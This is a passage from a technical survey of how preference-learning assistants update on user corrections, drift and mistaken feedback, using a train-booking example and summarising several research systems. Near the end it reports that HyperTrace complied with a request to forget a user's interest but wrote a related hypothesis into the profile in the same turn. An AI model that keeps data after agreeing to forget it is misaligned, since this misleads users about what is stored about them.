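Correlation can also hide a missing feature. In a separate test, 12 people guided the arm through a whole movement while keeping a cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, it correctly had little confidence in any set of weights. From another, some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and it confidently inferred that people wanted to protect the laptop. Similarly, if quiet carriages are mostly on expensive trains, an assistant with no feature for quietness could decide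 that a user who chooses them doesn't mind paying more. Its recommendations might be good until the user takes a route where the expensive trains are noisy.

More features make misspecification harder to detect, because some combination of weights can then explain almost any single correction. The agent needs many varied corrections before it can tell that no one combination explains them all. A low β̂ can also result from a careless person or a likelihood that describes human choices badly, and the method can't distinguish either cause from a missing feature.

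The robot version also requires the designer to choose how widely Δ varies when the features don't explain a correction. If that range is far too wide or far too narrow, the method goes back to learning from every correction. An assistant that ranks trains has no physical push to measure, so the joint estimate of β and the weights is a better starting point than the formula for β̂.

### Repairing a feature or adding one

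An agent that ignores a correction it can't explain may be discarding the most useful one it has received. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a perfect correction can look inexplicable if the agent's features are at fault. It distinguishes missing features from existing features that don't work in a new setting. If the agent treats every failure as a missing feature, its list of features keeps growing, and the extra ones can create false correlations.

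Their example is a robot that learned to keep its distance from a laptop in one position. Someone then moves the laptop, and the learned feature stays behind. When a person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, the robot does the following:

1. It finds that none of its current features explains the push.
2. It shifts both the planned path and the corrected path back by the distance the laptop moved.
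3. It calculates how well each feature would explain the push there.
4. If one of them does, it moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If none does, it asks the person for demonstrations from which to learn a new feature.

In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, the features for both objects were zero on the planned and corrected paths near the laptop's new position. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature was still zero. The robot therefore identified the laptop as the reason for the push. The method assumes that each correction concerns one feature, and the designer has to set a threshold for when an explanation is good enough. Lourenço and colleagues tested it only on a simulated arm, so it isn't clear how well it would work on ordinary users' corrections.

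A train assistant can run into the same two problems. If its timetable is out of date, it may record a new through train as needing a change, and corrections in favour of that train will look strange until someone fixes the data. Adding a feature called "good train" would only hide the error. A quiet carriage, by contrast, is a missing feature. The easiest way to discover it is to ask the user why they chose D, but the assistant can use the answer only if it can look up which trains have a quiet carriage.

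Once the designer has added "quiet", the assistant should go back to the estimate it held before the five unexplained corrections and replay them. Suppose that estimate was (0.56, 0.33, 0.20), with a weight of zero on "quiet". Each replacement of B with D now has a feature difference of (-0.3, -0.3, 0, 1). With η = 0.1, three additive updates put D first but reduce the weights on "cheap" and "quick" to 0.47 and 0.24. Three one-feature updates also put D first, but they change only the weight on "quiet", which rises to 0.3. The assistant can replay the corrections only if it stored the options themselves and not just Δ, because the old differences have no entry for "quiet".

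### Reading several corrections together

Sometimes a correction looks wrong because it is only one in a series. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which squeezes the bag, and then moves the other arm to stop the squeezing. A robot that learns from each push separately would conclude from the first that the person wants the bag squeezed.

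Something similar can happen with a return ticket. Suppose the assistant books both legs with one company, and the traveller wants to switch both to another company's direct trains. The app allows only one change at a time, and mixing companies is expensive. All the trains are equally fast.

| Version of the trip | Cheap | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Original booking | 0.9 | 0 |
| After the first edit | 0.2 | 0.5 |
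| After the second edit | 0.8 | 1 |

On its own, the first edit suggests that the traveller hardly cares about price. If the edits are treated as independent, with β = 5, they favour w* over a thriftier traveller with weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) by 1.7 to 1. The ratio falls below 1.1 to 1 when only the final trip is compared with the original. Most of the apparent evidence against the thriftier traveller comes from a mixed ticket that either traveller would have had to pass through to reach the final trip.

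Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. For K corrections that produce versions y₁ to y_K, the score is

Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ w·φ(yₜ) − γ × (total squared effort).

An α below 1 gives earlier versions less weight, and γ sets how much the person minds effort. The likelihood is the exponential of this score, divided by the exponential of the best score that someone with weights w could have reached in K corrections, so unavoidable detours don't lower it. With α = 0.5 and equal effort for each edit, both travellers would do best by making exactly these two edits, so the sequence gives no evidence for one traveller over the other.

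The best possible scores take a long time to find, so Li and colleagues calculate them in advance for a sample of weight vectors. During the task, the robot only has to score what the person did. In online and in-person experiments, people conveyed their objectives better when the robot used the joint reading than when it treated corrections as independent or looked only at the final path. A robot that looks only at the final path also has to wait until the task is over, so it cannot improve its behaviour during that task.

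A travel assistant can usually wait until the user confirms the booking to update its preference estimate, then compare the final trip with its own first proposal and ignore the versions in between. The additive rule gives the same result if the assistant adds up the edits without changing its proposal between them, because the two feature differences sum to (-0.1, 0, 1.0), the difference between the final trip and the original.

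### Corrections that arrive late

An agent also has to decide which output a correction refers to. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons asked eight people to correct a robot arm that made deliberate mistakes while inserting a peg, pouring foam balls, and drawing and erasing a square. They found a significant delay between the start of a mistake and the person's response. The participants had seen the correct movement and knew mistakes were coming, so people who aren't watching for mistakes may well take longer.

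When a person pushes a robot late, the robot can attribute the correction to the wrong object. If its arm passes over a laptop and the person reacts only when it reaches a vase, the correction changes the path near the vase. Pang and colleagues therefore treat the movement just before the push as an example of what not to do. Their robot learns a target pattern of movement from a weighted average of examples, with a positive weight for the corrected path and a negative weight for the unwanted movement. They also tried using the path the robot had planned to follow next as the negative example. Including the behaviour that the person was correcting improved performance significantly more than adding corrected paths alone.

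An agent with explicit weights already uses the rejected output as a negative example when it computes Δ. When a correction is delayed, it is unclear whether earlier outputs should count too. If the agent books A on three Mondays without comment from the user, who then replaces it with B on the fourth, the user may have disliked A all along or may have a heavy suitcase this time. Counting all four bookings as mistakes would make the step four times as large because of one correction. It is safer to learn only from the booking the user changed, and to stop treating the earlier three as approval.

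Flags need more care, because a user can press the button long after the output that annoyed them. Suppose the user takes train A on Monday, misses the connection, and presses the button on Thursday while the assistant is showing train B, which is direct. If the assistant applies the flag to B, it will learn to avoid direct trains. It should keep a record of recent bookings and ask which one was wrong before it changes any weights.

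## Telling a changed preference from a mistaken correction

Suppose a traveller has corrected the train assistant ten times, always choosing a cheaper, slower train, but in the eleventh correction they choose a fast, expensive one. The traveller may have tapped the wrong train. Their preferences may have changed for good, which researchers call drift. Or they may want fast trains only when travelling for work. The assistant should ignore the correction only if it was a mistake.

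The table assumes that the eleventh trip was the first for work, and that people choose according to their preferences nine times out of ten. The starting probabilities are guesses.

| Explanation | Probability before the correction | Probability after it | Chance that the next choice favours speed (leisure trip) | Chance that the next choice favours speed (work trip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, nothing has changed | 88% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
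| Lasting change | 2% | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| Fast trains for work only | 10% | 46% | 10% | 90% |

A single correction isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The correction is equally likely under a lasting change and a work-only preference, so the odds between them stay at the designer's initial guess of five to one. If the traveller picks a fast train for work again on the next trip, the probability of the work-only explanation rises to 76%. If they pick a fast train for a leisure trip instead, a lasting change becomes the most probable explanation, at 48%. A cheap train on a leisure trip nearly rules out a lasting change but doesn't distinguish a slip from a work-only preference.

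A traveller whose preference hasn't changed often has nothing to correct. The assistant already lists cheap trains first, so a traveller who still wants one books it. An assistant that learns only from corrections would see only the evidence against its estimate. It should therefore also count bookings as evidence for the estimate, provided that the traveller opened the list.

### How much weight old corrections keep

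With a constant step size, the additive rule moves the estimate as far after the eleventh correction as after the first. But the estimate is a sum, so the order of the corrections doesn't affect it. If the assistant started with no preference between price and speed and all the feature differences are the same size, ten opposite corrections would cancel the first ten, and an eleventh would reverse the preference.

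A constant step gradually reduces the influence of older corrections when the rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new measurement. With a fraction of 0.1, each measurement multiplies the influence of all the earlier ones by 0.9, called the forgetting factor. The newest correction has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, then 0.81 and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the assistant has an effective memory of about ten corrections.

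| Rule | Fast choices needed to outweigh 10 cheap ones | To outweigh 100 cheap ones |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, constant step | 11 | 101 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 5 | 7 |
| Forgetting factor 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Few people correct an assistant a hundred times, but the count rises quickly if it includes bookings. With a factor of 0.5, one slip outweighs everything the traveller did before. Even with 0.9, the estimate never becomes more precise than a plain average of 19 corrections, however many the traveller makes.

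### Widening the uncertainty without moving the estimate

Adding a little variance to each weight between updates makes a Kalman filter discount older corrections. Suppose each correction measures one weight with a noise variance of 0.05, and the weight's initial variance is 0.04. Without added variance, the eleventh measurement moves the estimate 8% of the way to the measured value, and the hundred-and-first moves it only 1%. Adding a variance of 0.00056 before each measurement keeps this fraction from falling below 10%, which matches a forgetting factor of 0.9.

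*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to prepare a Gaussian belief for the next observation. Here P is the current covariance, and ŵ₀ and P₀ are the original estimate and covariance.

| Method | Estimate before the next correction | Covariance before the next correction |
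|---|---|---|
| Added variance | ŵ | P + Q |
| Multiplied variance | ŵ | P/f, with f below 1 |
| Reversion to the prior | γŵ + (1 − γ)ŵ₀ | γ²P + (1 − γ²)P₀ |
| Reset | ŵ₀ | P₀ |

Reversion and reset both move the estimate. Suppose the assistant has learned the true weights, w* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), after starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and applies reversion with γ = 0.9 every week. After 22 weeks without a trip, it would list train A above train B again, although the user has given no sign of wanting that. Reversion makes sense only if people's preferences tend to return to the assistant's starting estimate. If a weight is as likely to have risen as fallen, its expected value stays the same and only the uncertainty grows. The assistant should then keep recommending B and change its estimate more in response to the next correction.

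An agent with a single estimate can get a similar effect by multiplying all its weights by 0.9. The ratios between the weights, and therefore the rankings, don't change, but the next additive step has more influence because they are smaller. This doesn't work if the agent rescales the weights to sum to one.

Multiplying the variance can make it grow too large when many corrections give no evidence about a feature. If the traveller makes a hundred corrections on routes where every train is direct, dividing by 0.9 each time raises the variance of "direct" from 0.04 to about 1,500, while adding 0.00056 each time raises it only to 0.096. With either method, the designer should cap the variance at its starting value, since an estimate based on old evidence is at least as certain as one based on no evidence.

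### Forgetting by the day or by the correction

Ten corrections may span an afternoon of holiday planning or a year of occasional trips. A forgetting factor applied per correction discounts the oldest one equally in both cases. The table compares this method with forgetting by elapsed time, where a correction's weight halves every 180 days.

| Weight remaining | Factor of 0.9 per correction | Halving every 180 days |
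|---|---|---|
| First of ten corrections made in one afternoon | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| First of ten corrections spread over a year | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Latest correction after a year with no others | 1.00 | 0.25 |

People's preferences change with events such as a new job or the birth of a child, which don't depend on how often they correct the agent. An agent that discounts old evidence at each correction therefore loses good evidence when a user makes many corrections in one afternoon, yet discounts nothing during a year without corrections. Discounting daily works better when corrections are rare, but the rate must be slow enough. A factor of 0.9 per day would reduce a correction's weight to 0.04 within a month, so an occasional traveller's assistant would retain almost nothing from earlier trips.

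In a Kalman filter, the designer can add variance in proportion to the time since the last correction. Suppose a weight's variance is 0.005 and grows by 0.02 a year. A second correction on the same afternoon moves the estimate 9% of the way to the new measurement, while one a year later moves it 33% of the way.

The time since the last piece of evidence also helps to tell a lasting change in preference from a slip. Suppose the traveller has a 10% chance of a lasting change each year and makes slips 10% of the time. If a surprising correction comes a day after the last piece of evidence, the probability that it reflects a lasting change is about 0.25%. If it comes after a year, the probability is 50%.

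### Detecting a change and starting again

Added variance suits gradual drift. For sudden changes, a change-point detector keeps a separate estimate for each possible time of the last change, based only on evidence after that time. When a recent change becomes the best explanation, the assistant in effect returns to its prior and learns again.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a change before each correction, and that after a change the traveller is equally likely to prefer cheap or fast trains. If the traveller slips 10% of the time, one fast choice after ten cheap ones raises the probability of a recent change to about 9%. A second fast choice in a row raises it to 49%, and a third to 90%. If the first fast choice is followed by a cheap one instead, the probability falls to 3%. The detector switches its estimate to fast after about three fast choices in a row, whether they follow ten cheap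 choices or a hundred.

*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) notes that most methods assume either abrupt change or gradual drift. Duran-Martin and colleagues propose a hybrid that moves the estimate part of the way back to the prior if the probability that nothing has changed is above a threshold, and resets it otherwise. At a probability of 91%, for instance, the estimate would move 9% of the way.

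A full reset also discards what is still true. A traveller who starts paying for speed may still dislike changing trains just as much. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that chooses among responses from different language models. The system tracks its average prediction error for each user. When a new error exceeds that average, the system restores uncertainty only along the features of the response it misjudged, in proportion to the squared error and never above the starting level. In the train assistant's filter, this would mean adding a multiple of ΔΔᵀ to P. If both trains were direct, the assistant would become less certain about price and speed but not about directness. This adaptation is untested, because PEARL uses uncertainty to decide which responses to try, not how far to move the estimate.

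With 1,500 users, 21 language models and moderate simulated drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as choosing the highest prediction. One surprising error is enough to restore PEARL's uncertainty, which is a weakness for a train assistant because a slip also produces such an error. PEARL restored uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. The analysis of how quickly it responds assumes that errors stay high after a change, but that pattern distinguishes a change from a slip only in hindsight.

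### Separate weights for work trips

Simply discounting old data can't solve the work-trip problem because the old preference comes back. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *BAM* and propose letting the agent choose which past observations to use. If a traveller alternated between ten leisure trips and ten work trips, an assistant that learned from every trip with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would favour the wrong kind of train on the first four trips of each block, however long the pattern continued.

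Keeping a separate vector for each context avoids this, but it splits evidence that is already scarce. Twelve corrections a year, spread evenly across four contexts, leave three for each. A compromise is to keep one set of general weights and add an adjustment for work trips that starts at zero. What the assistant learns about changing trains from holiday trips then still applies to work trips, and the adjustment records only the difference. The assistant must know the purpose of a trip before it ranks the trains, perhaps from a calendar entry or the payment card used.

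### Tracking a shift from ratings

PREFER, the review summariser from Roy and colleagues, learns from a rating between 0 and 1 instead of an edit. It subtracts the user's recent average rating, b, from the new rating, r, and then updates the topic weights, which sum to one, by a form of mirror descent. This amounts to the multiplicative rule with (r − b)zₖ in place of Δₖ, where zₖ is the share of the chosen review sentences about topic k. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), η is 1, and a summary entirely about the third topic gets a rating 0.3 above average. The new weights are (0.58, 0.29, 0.13).

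A minimum weight, δ, stops any topic from disappearing, so its weight can rise again if the user becomes interested in it later. But the step size shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. With the decay constant set to 1, the hundredth step is about a seventh the size of the first, so the same change takes longer to learn if it happens later.

The regret bound includes the path variation, which is the total absolute change in the user's true weights. Moving directly from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) adds 0.8, whether overnight or over a year. With ten topics and a minimum weight of 0.01, a complete switch from one topic to another roughly triples the bound's first term. The bound applies to a substitute loss calculated from the ratings, and Roy and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the system recovers the true preferences.

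In the drift test, a simulated user's interest moved steadily from one topic to another, and the estimates lagged behind. A version that added randomness to its choice of sentences gradually shifted weight to the new topic, whereas one that always chose the top-scoring sentences recovered less well. It kept showing the old topic, so it received little evidence about the new one. The drift results appear as curves, without a summary score. With stable preferences, the version with randomness reached a normalised utility of 0.40 in the last 20 of 100 rounds, compared with 0.10 without updates. The human study didn't test adaptation to drift.

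Reranks are less vulnerable to this problem than ratings. A traveller can move a fast train up even if the assistant ranked it last, but not if the assistant left it off the list.

### Asking before acting and correcting afterwards

The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) stores short written notes about each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it and it revises its notes.

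The test has four phases:

1. The agent starts with no notes and learns each user's preferences from feedback.
2. It handles new tasks for the same users without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent repeats the tasks from the first phase with feedback.
4. It handles new tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The household test had 40 simulated users and 30 tasks per user in each phase. The shopping test had 20 users and 45 tasks. In each shopping task, the agent chose one of three products or none. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agents and simulated most of the users' replies. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents did correctly in the second and fourth phases.

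| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household test, the agent that only asked questions did worse after preferences changed than one with no memory. Its old notes made every request seem clear, so it stopped asking. Corrections fixed this. Adding questions to corrections made no clear difference to the final household score, because the 0.5-point gap was within the margin of error. Questions helped most at the beginning, when the agent had no notes yet. Comparisons between phases are less reliable because the later tasks were probably easier. An agent without memory can't adapt, yet its household score rose by 12.5 points.

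Liang and colleagues also derive error bounds. If a single change is equally likely to come at any point and the agent never learns from corrections, it makes at least about T/4 mistakes on average over T tasks, because nothing tells it when the change happened. An agent that uses both kinds of feedback makes at most about

K + γT/mᵏ

mistakes on average, where K is the number of changes, γ is the share of ambiguous tasks, and the agent asks k questions with m possible answers before each of those. For 100 trips with two changes, 20 ambiguous requests and one three-way question each, the limit is about nine mistakes.

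The proof assumes that answers contain no errors, that each question reduces the probability of the wrong explanations to at most 1/m of its previous value, and that a correction after a mistake reveals the right action. Under the last assumption, the agent doesn't need to tell a changed preference from a mistaken correction, because every correction is right and it should always believe the newest one. With real users, many mistaken corrections would cause such an agent to make a new mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle mistaken feedback.

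Their simulated users also announce the change. One says that herbal tea used to be their favourite but that they now prefer coffee. A traveller who drags a train up a list doesn't explain why, but the assistant can ask by offering three buttons labelled "just this once", "for work trips" and "from now on". With the probabilities in the first table, a truthful answer would provide 1.35 bits of information, about five times as much as the best question about trains in the earlier example with three candidate vectors. A traveller could choose "just this once" because of a suitcase, a late meeting or a slip, none of which should change the general weights. The assistant should ask only after a surprising correction, so it would rarely interrupt the traveller.

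### What simulated drift leaves out

Simulated preference changes tend to be larger and clearer than real ones. In the household test, Liang and colleagues reversed the reasoning behind each user's preferences, so someone who wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. In the shopping test, they reshuffled the product features each user liked. PEARL's formal analysis likewise turns a user's best option into their worst. These tests show whether an agent can discard an outdated estimate, but not whether it would detect that someone had become slightly more willing to pay for speed.

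Preference changes are also simpler in simulations. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) changes every user's preferences at round 250, halfway through the run, whereas a real assistant might get only three corrections between changes. The simulated changes also happen regardless of what the agent shows, although a real agent's recommendations can influence what people come to like.

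*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* tests noisy feedback, sparse feedback and drift separately. The most important omission is a test that combines drift with mistakes. An agent can safely discount surprising corrections when only noise is present and safely believe them when only drift is present. A method could therefore do well in both tests and still misread the traveller's eleventh correction, because neither test requires it to tell a mistake from a changed preference.

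## Preference estimates written in words

Many agents built on language models keep their preference estimate as sentences instead of weights. When the user moves train B above train A, such an agent might add "prefers direct trains" to its notes. It uses a language model to write this sentence and to read it before the next booking. Liang and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on household and shopping tasks.

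### What a sentence gains and loses

A sentence can include conditions that a short list of weights can't express, such as "avoid changes on work trips unless the direct train costs twice as much". It can also describe a preference the designer never thought of. The user who kept choosing train D for its quiet carriage misled the assistant because φ had no entry for quiet. An agent with written notes can record "will pay more for a quiet carriage" as soon as the user explains the choice.

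The drawback of writing a preference estimate in words is that no rule determines how much one correction changes it. If a person corrects a ranking by moving B above A, several different written estimates fit that correction, and they lead to different recommendations.

| What the model writes | Train it would then put first |
|---|---|
| "Prefers direct trains" | B or C |
| "Prefers fast, direct trains" | C |
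| "Will pay a little more to avoid a change" | A or B, depending on what counts as a little |

When an agent keeps its preference estimate as written notes, the size of each update depends on how the model words it, whereas the designer can choose the step size for an estimate stored as weights. A second identical correction may change nothing because the notes already contain that sentence, so they can look the same after one correction as after fifty.

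A sentence like "prefers direct trains" also doesn't specify how much more the user would pay to avoid a change, so whichever language model reads it has to supply that amount. The model's interpretation can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the options in *Semantic Bandits*.

### Describing each edit

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced CIPHER, a method for writing assistants that learns from edits without changing the language model's parameters. For each request, it works as follows:

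1. It finds the k earlier requests most similar to the new one by comparing their embeddings.
2. It retrieves the preference description stored with each of them. If k is more than one, the language model merges the descriptions.
3. The model writes a draft with the merged description in its prompt.
4. If the user changes the draft by more than a set amount, the model writes a new description that explains the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

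Gao and colleagues tested it on summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 requests for each task. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played a user whose preferences depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a playful story for news. The agent was not told which kind of document it had. The table shows the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced.

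| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for everything, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True description supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by nearly a third on summaries and two-thirds on emails. A version with different embeddings cut editing on emails by 73%. Using a single description for all summaries was worse than not learning at all. Much of the benefit therefore comes from retrieval, which limits where each description applies without anyone having to specify this. CIPHER still needed five times as much editing as an agent given the true preferences. Its most common failure on summaries was misinterpreting the edit, such as failing to infer that the user wanted short sentences.

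Step 4 treats an unedited draft as approval of every phrase in the description, including phrases that made no difference. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER's description also included a preference for bullet points, which was still there in round 193. Copying descriptions forward may be one reason the mistake lasted.

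### Turning a correction into a scoped rule

When people correct a coding agent, they often state a rule outright, such as "clean up temporary files before you finish". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, describe a system that stores such corrections as rules and tries to enforce them:

1. It checks whether the user's message contains a correction that could matter later.
2. It reads the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to. Any rule it writes must rest on the user's own words.
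3. It decides whether the requirement should last and where it applies. "Be detailed this time" affects only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes a stored rule. If the scope is unclear, it stores nothing.
4. It compares the requirement with existing rules, then keeps, revises, replaces or adds one. It removes a requirement only if the user retracts it.
5. Where possible, it prepares an automatic check and tests it on three to nine invented cases.
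6. In later tasks, it gives the agent the relevant rules and runs their checks. If the agent breaks a rule, the system can block the action or ask for a revision.

The third step uses information that a rerank lacks. A user who says "this time" has told the agent that their lasting preferences haven't changed. In a test with 192 instructions, the system stored none of the 48 temporary ones and 113 of the 120 lasting ones. However, the researchers had written these instructions in eight fixed patterns, and real messages are less uniform. On 16 corrections from real logs, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, but also chose the right rule to change in only 13 of those.

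The checks address the problem that a language model can break a rule in its prompt. An agent that ranks options by ŵ·φ avoids this problem because it necessarily uses its estimate. Zhou and colleagues measured compliance with 29 checks from one person's history of correcting coding agents. On average, six models complied 31.6% of the time without any rules, 54.0% with relevant rules as plain text, and 70.1% with rules that included explicit checks.

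The main experiments used two benchmarks. ClawArena has multi-step tasks in a workspace whose files change, and the MemoryArena tasks involved planning group travel. Three simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase but not afterward. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem is a memory system that stores and retrieves information about the user.

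| Model and benchmark | No memory | PGMem | Selected rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

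For travel planning, plain-text rules did nearly as well as the full system. On ClawArena, checking and revision lowered the violation rate by another 15 to 16 percentage points and barely changed task scores. But the same model, GPT-6 Luna, ran TellOnce's checks, played the users and judged the violations. If the checker and the judge detect the same kinds of mistake, the results overstate how well TellOnce works. TellOnce also used extra computation, and Zhou and colleagues didn't equalize computation across methods.

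Feedback about the work itself also carried over to new tasks, but less strongly. With rules learned from 60 programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 on its first attempts at 49 new ones, compared with 37.0 without the rules.

Rules also become harder to find as they accumulate. When the library grew from 47 rules to 497, the system selected 80% of the relevant rules, down from 93%. A list of three weights avoids this problem because corrections don't make it longer.

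### Deciding whether a failure warrants a change

Rewriting the rules after every failure lets one misleading answer damage a good estimate. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, add a critic to guard against this. Their system, CLIPR, first asks the user a few questions and writes a numbered list of rules. The user then accepts or rejects each of the agent's decisions, and CLIPR tracks accuracy in batches. Once it has enough batches to compare, the critic intervenes only if

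average accuracy so far − accuracy of the latest batch > α × standard deviation.

If the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 10 points, the latest batch would have to fall below 65% under the α of 1.5 that Hyk and Saisubramanian used. The critic, which is also a language model, then decides whether to examine the failures more closely, whether to question the user, and whether the user's answer justifies new rules. CLIPR tests any new rules on decisions the user has already judged and rejects them if they do worse than the old ones.

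Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this last safeguard with a simulated user that gave deliberately misleading answers. CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 rule changes that followed, but the researchers describe the resulting gain in accuracy as small.

The safeguard also affects how the agent would treat a changed preference. Suppose the train assistant's rule is "prefers cheap trains", which was right on ten leisure trips and wrong on three work trips. CLIPR would reject the new rule "prefers fast trains" because it fits only three of the thirteen trips. "Cheap trains for leisure, fast trains for work" fits all thirteen, and is the right rule if the preference depends on the purpose of the trip. But if the traveller had switched to fast trains for good, and the three most recent trips happened to be for work, the assistant would wrongly treat work trips as an exception. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume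 that preferences are stable and designed the critic to catch mistakes in the initial rules.

GATE, like CLIPR, questions the user, but it keeps the conversation itself instead of writing rules. Averaged over four language models, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 83% of kitchen tasks, compared with 73% for the better version of CIPHER and 64% for GATE. On tidying a house, CLIPR was right only 48% of the time, compared with 44% for CIPHER. CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer model calls than CIPHER because it rarely rewrote its rules.

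In a study with 30 people, CLIPR was right in 84% of familiar situations, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations, its lead over GATE was only two percentage points. Nearly all participants agreed that the written rules represented their preferences.

### Several written hypotheses with numerical weights

A single list of rules doesn't show which other explanations might fit the same corrections. HyperTrace, by Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, keeps five written hypotheses about the user, each with a weight, and the weights sum to one. After the user chooses among several replies, each weight changes according to how well its hypothesis predicted the choice:

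new weight ∝ old weight × P(choice | hypothesis).

This is Bayes' rule with each hypothesis written as a sentence instead of a preference vector. A language model rates every reply as if the hypothesis were true, and the usual choice formula turns the ratings into probabilities.

An agent might start with two equally weighted hypotheses about a user, "cares most about the fare" and "dislikes changing trains". The model might rate option A at 4 and option B at 3 under the first, and A at 1 and B at 4 under the second. The probability that the user picks B is then 27% under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second, so if the user does pick B, the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If every rating were doubled, it would rise to 0.89. The formula has no separate β, so the rating scale determines how much weight the agent gives a choice.

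The weights are not exact posterior probabilities either. The model may revise each hypothesis using the latest choice before rescoring it. The revised sentence keeps the old one's weight, although the earlier evidence supported the old wording. Its weight then rises if it predicts the latest choice, even though that choice was used to revise it. HyperTrace also merges hypotheses that have become too similar and writes new ones in their place, which keeps some alternatives open.

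At the end of a session, HyperTrace updates its long-term memory. The stored probability of each hypothesis moves a fraction α of the way to its final weight, where

α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) × √(1 − H).

Here n is the number of useful choices in the session, and H measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when all the weights are equal. The step size α can be large. If one hypothesis ends with a weight of 0.8 and the other four with 0.05 each, α is 0.45 after one useful choice and 0.68 after three. Written estimates usually lack a step size like this.

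Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 real users from PRISM, a collection of people's choices between chatbot replies, and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2. After 20 turns, it predicted 61.4% of choices on PRISM and 37.7% on PersonaMem-v2. The next best method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a summary of up to ten points after every choice, reached 54.4% and 30.4%.

A filter that skips uninformative turns, such as greetings, accounted for much of the advantage. It skipped about half of the turns on PRISM, and without it accuracy fell to 50.5%. Removing the long-term memory reduced accuracy to 54.9%. The main ablation tests didn't remove the numerical weights alone, so they don't measure how much the weights contributed.

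Preferences written as sentences are also hard for a system to forget completely. One simulated user asked HyperTrace not to remember an interest in classic African literature. HyperTrace complied, but in the same turn it wrote a related hypothesis about postcolonial literature, which ended up in the user's profile.

### When the language model only handles exceptions

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* contains the most direct comparison of words and numbers. The task is to choose which of several interchangeable tools to use, such as coffee-ordering apps. The preferred system divides the work into three steps:

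1. A language model identifies the general category of the request.
2. A small statistical learner picks the tool the user seems to prefer in that category.
3. The language model checks whether the user named a specific tool. If so, that tool replaces the learner's choice.

One version of the learner tracks how often each tool has succeeded. The other is LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that fits numerical weights to features of the request and the tool, and adds a bonus for tools whose estimates are uncertain. LinUCB keeps a matrix similar to the one in the second-order preference perceptron, so its updates get smaller as evidence accumulates.

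*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* tested these designs with 50 simulated users over 500 rounds, on 60 tools in ten categories. The table shows results with Qwen3-30B. The first two columns cover users who always want the same tool in a given category. The last column covers users whose choices vary, and shows how well the learned ranking of tools correlated with the true ranking.

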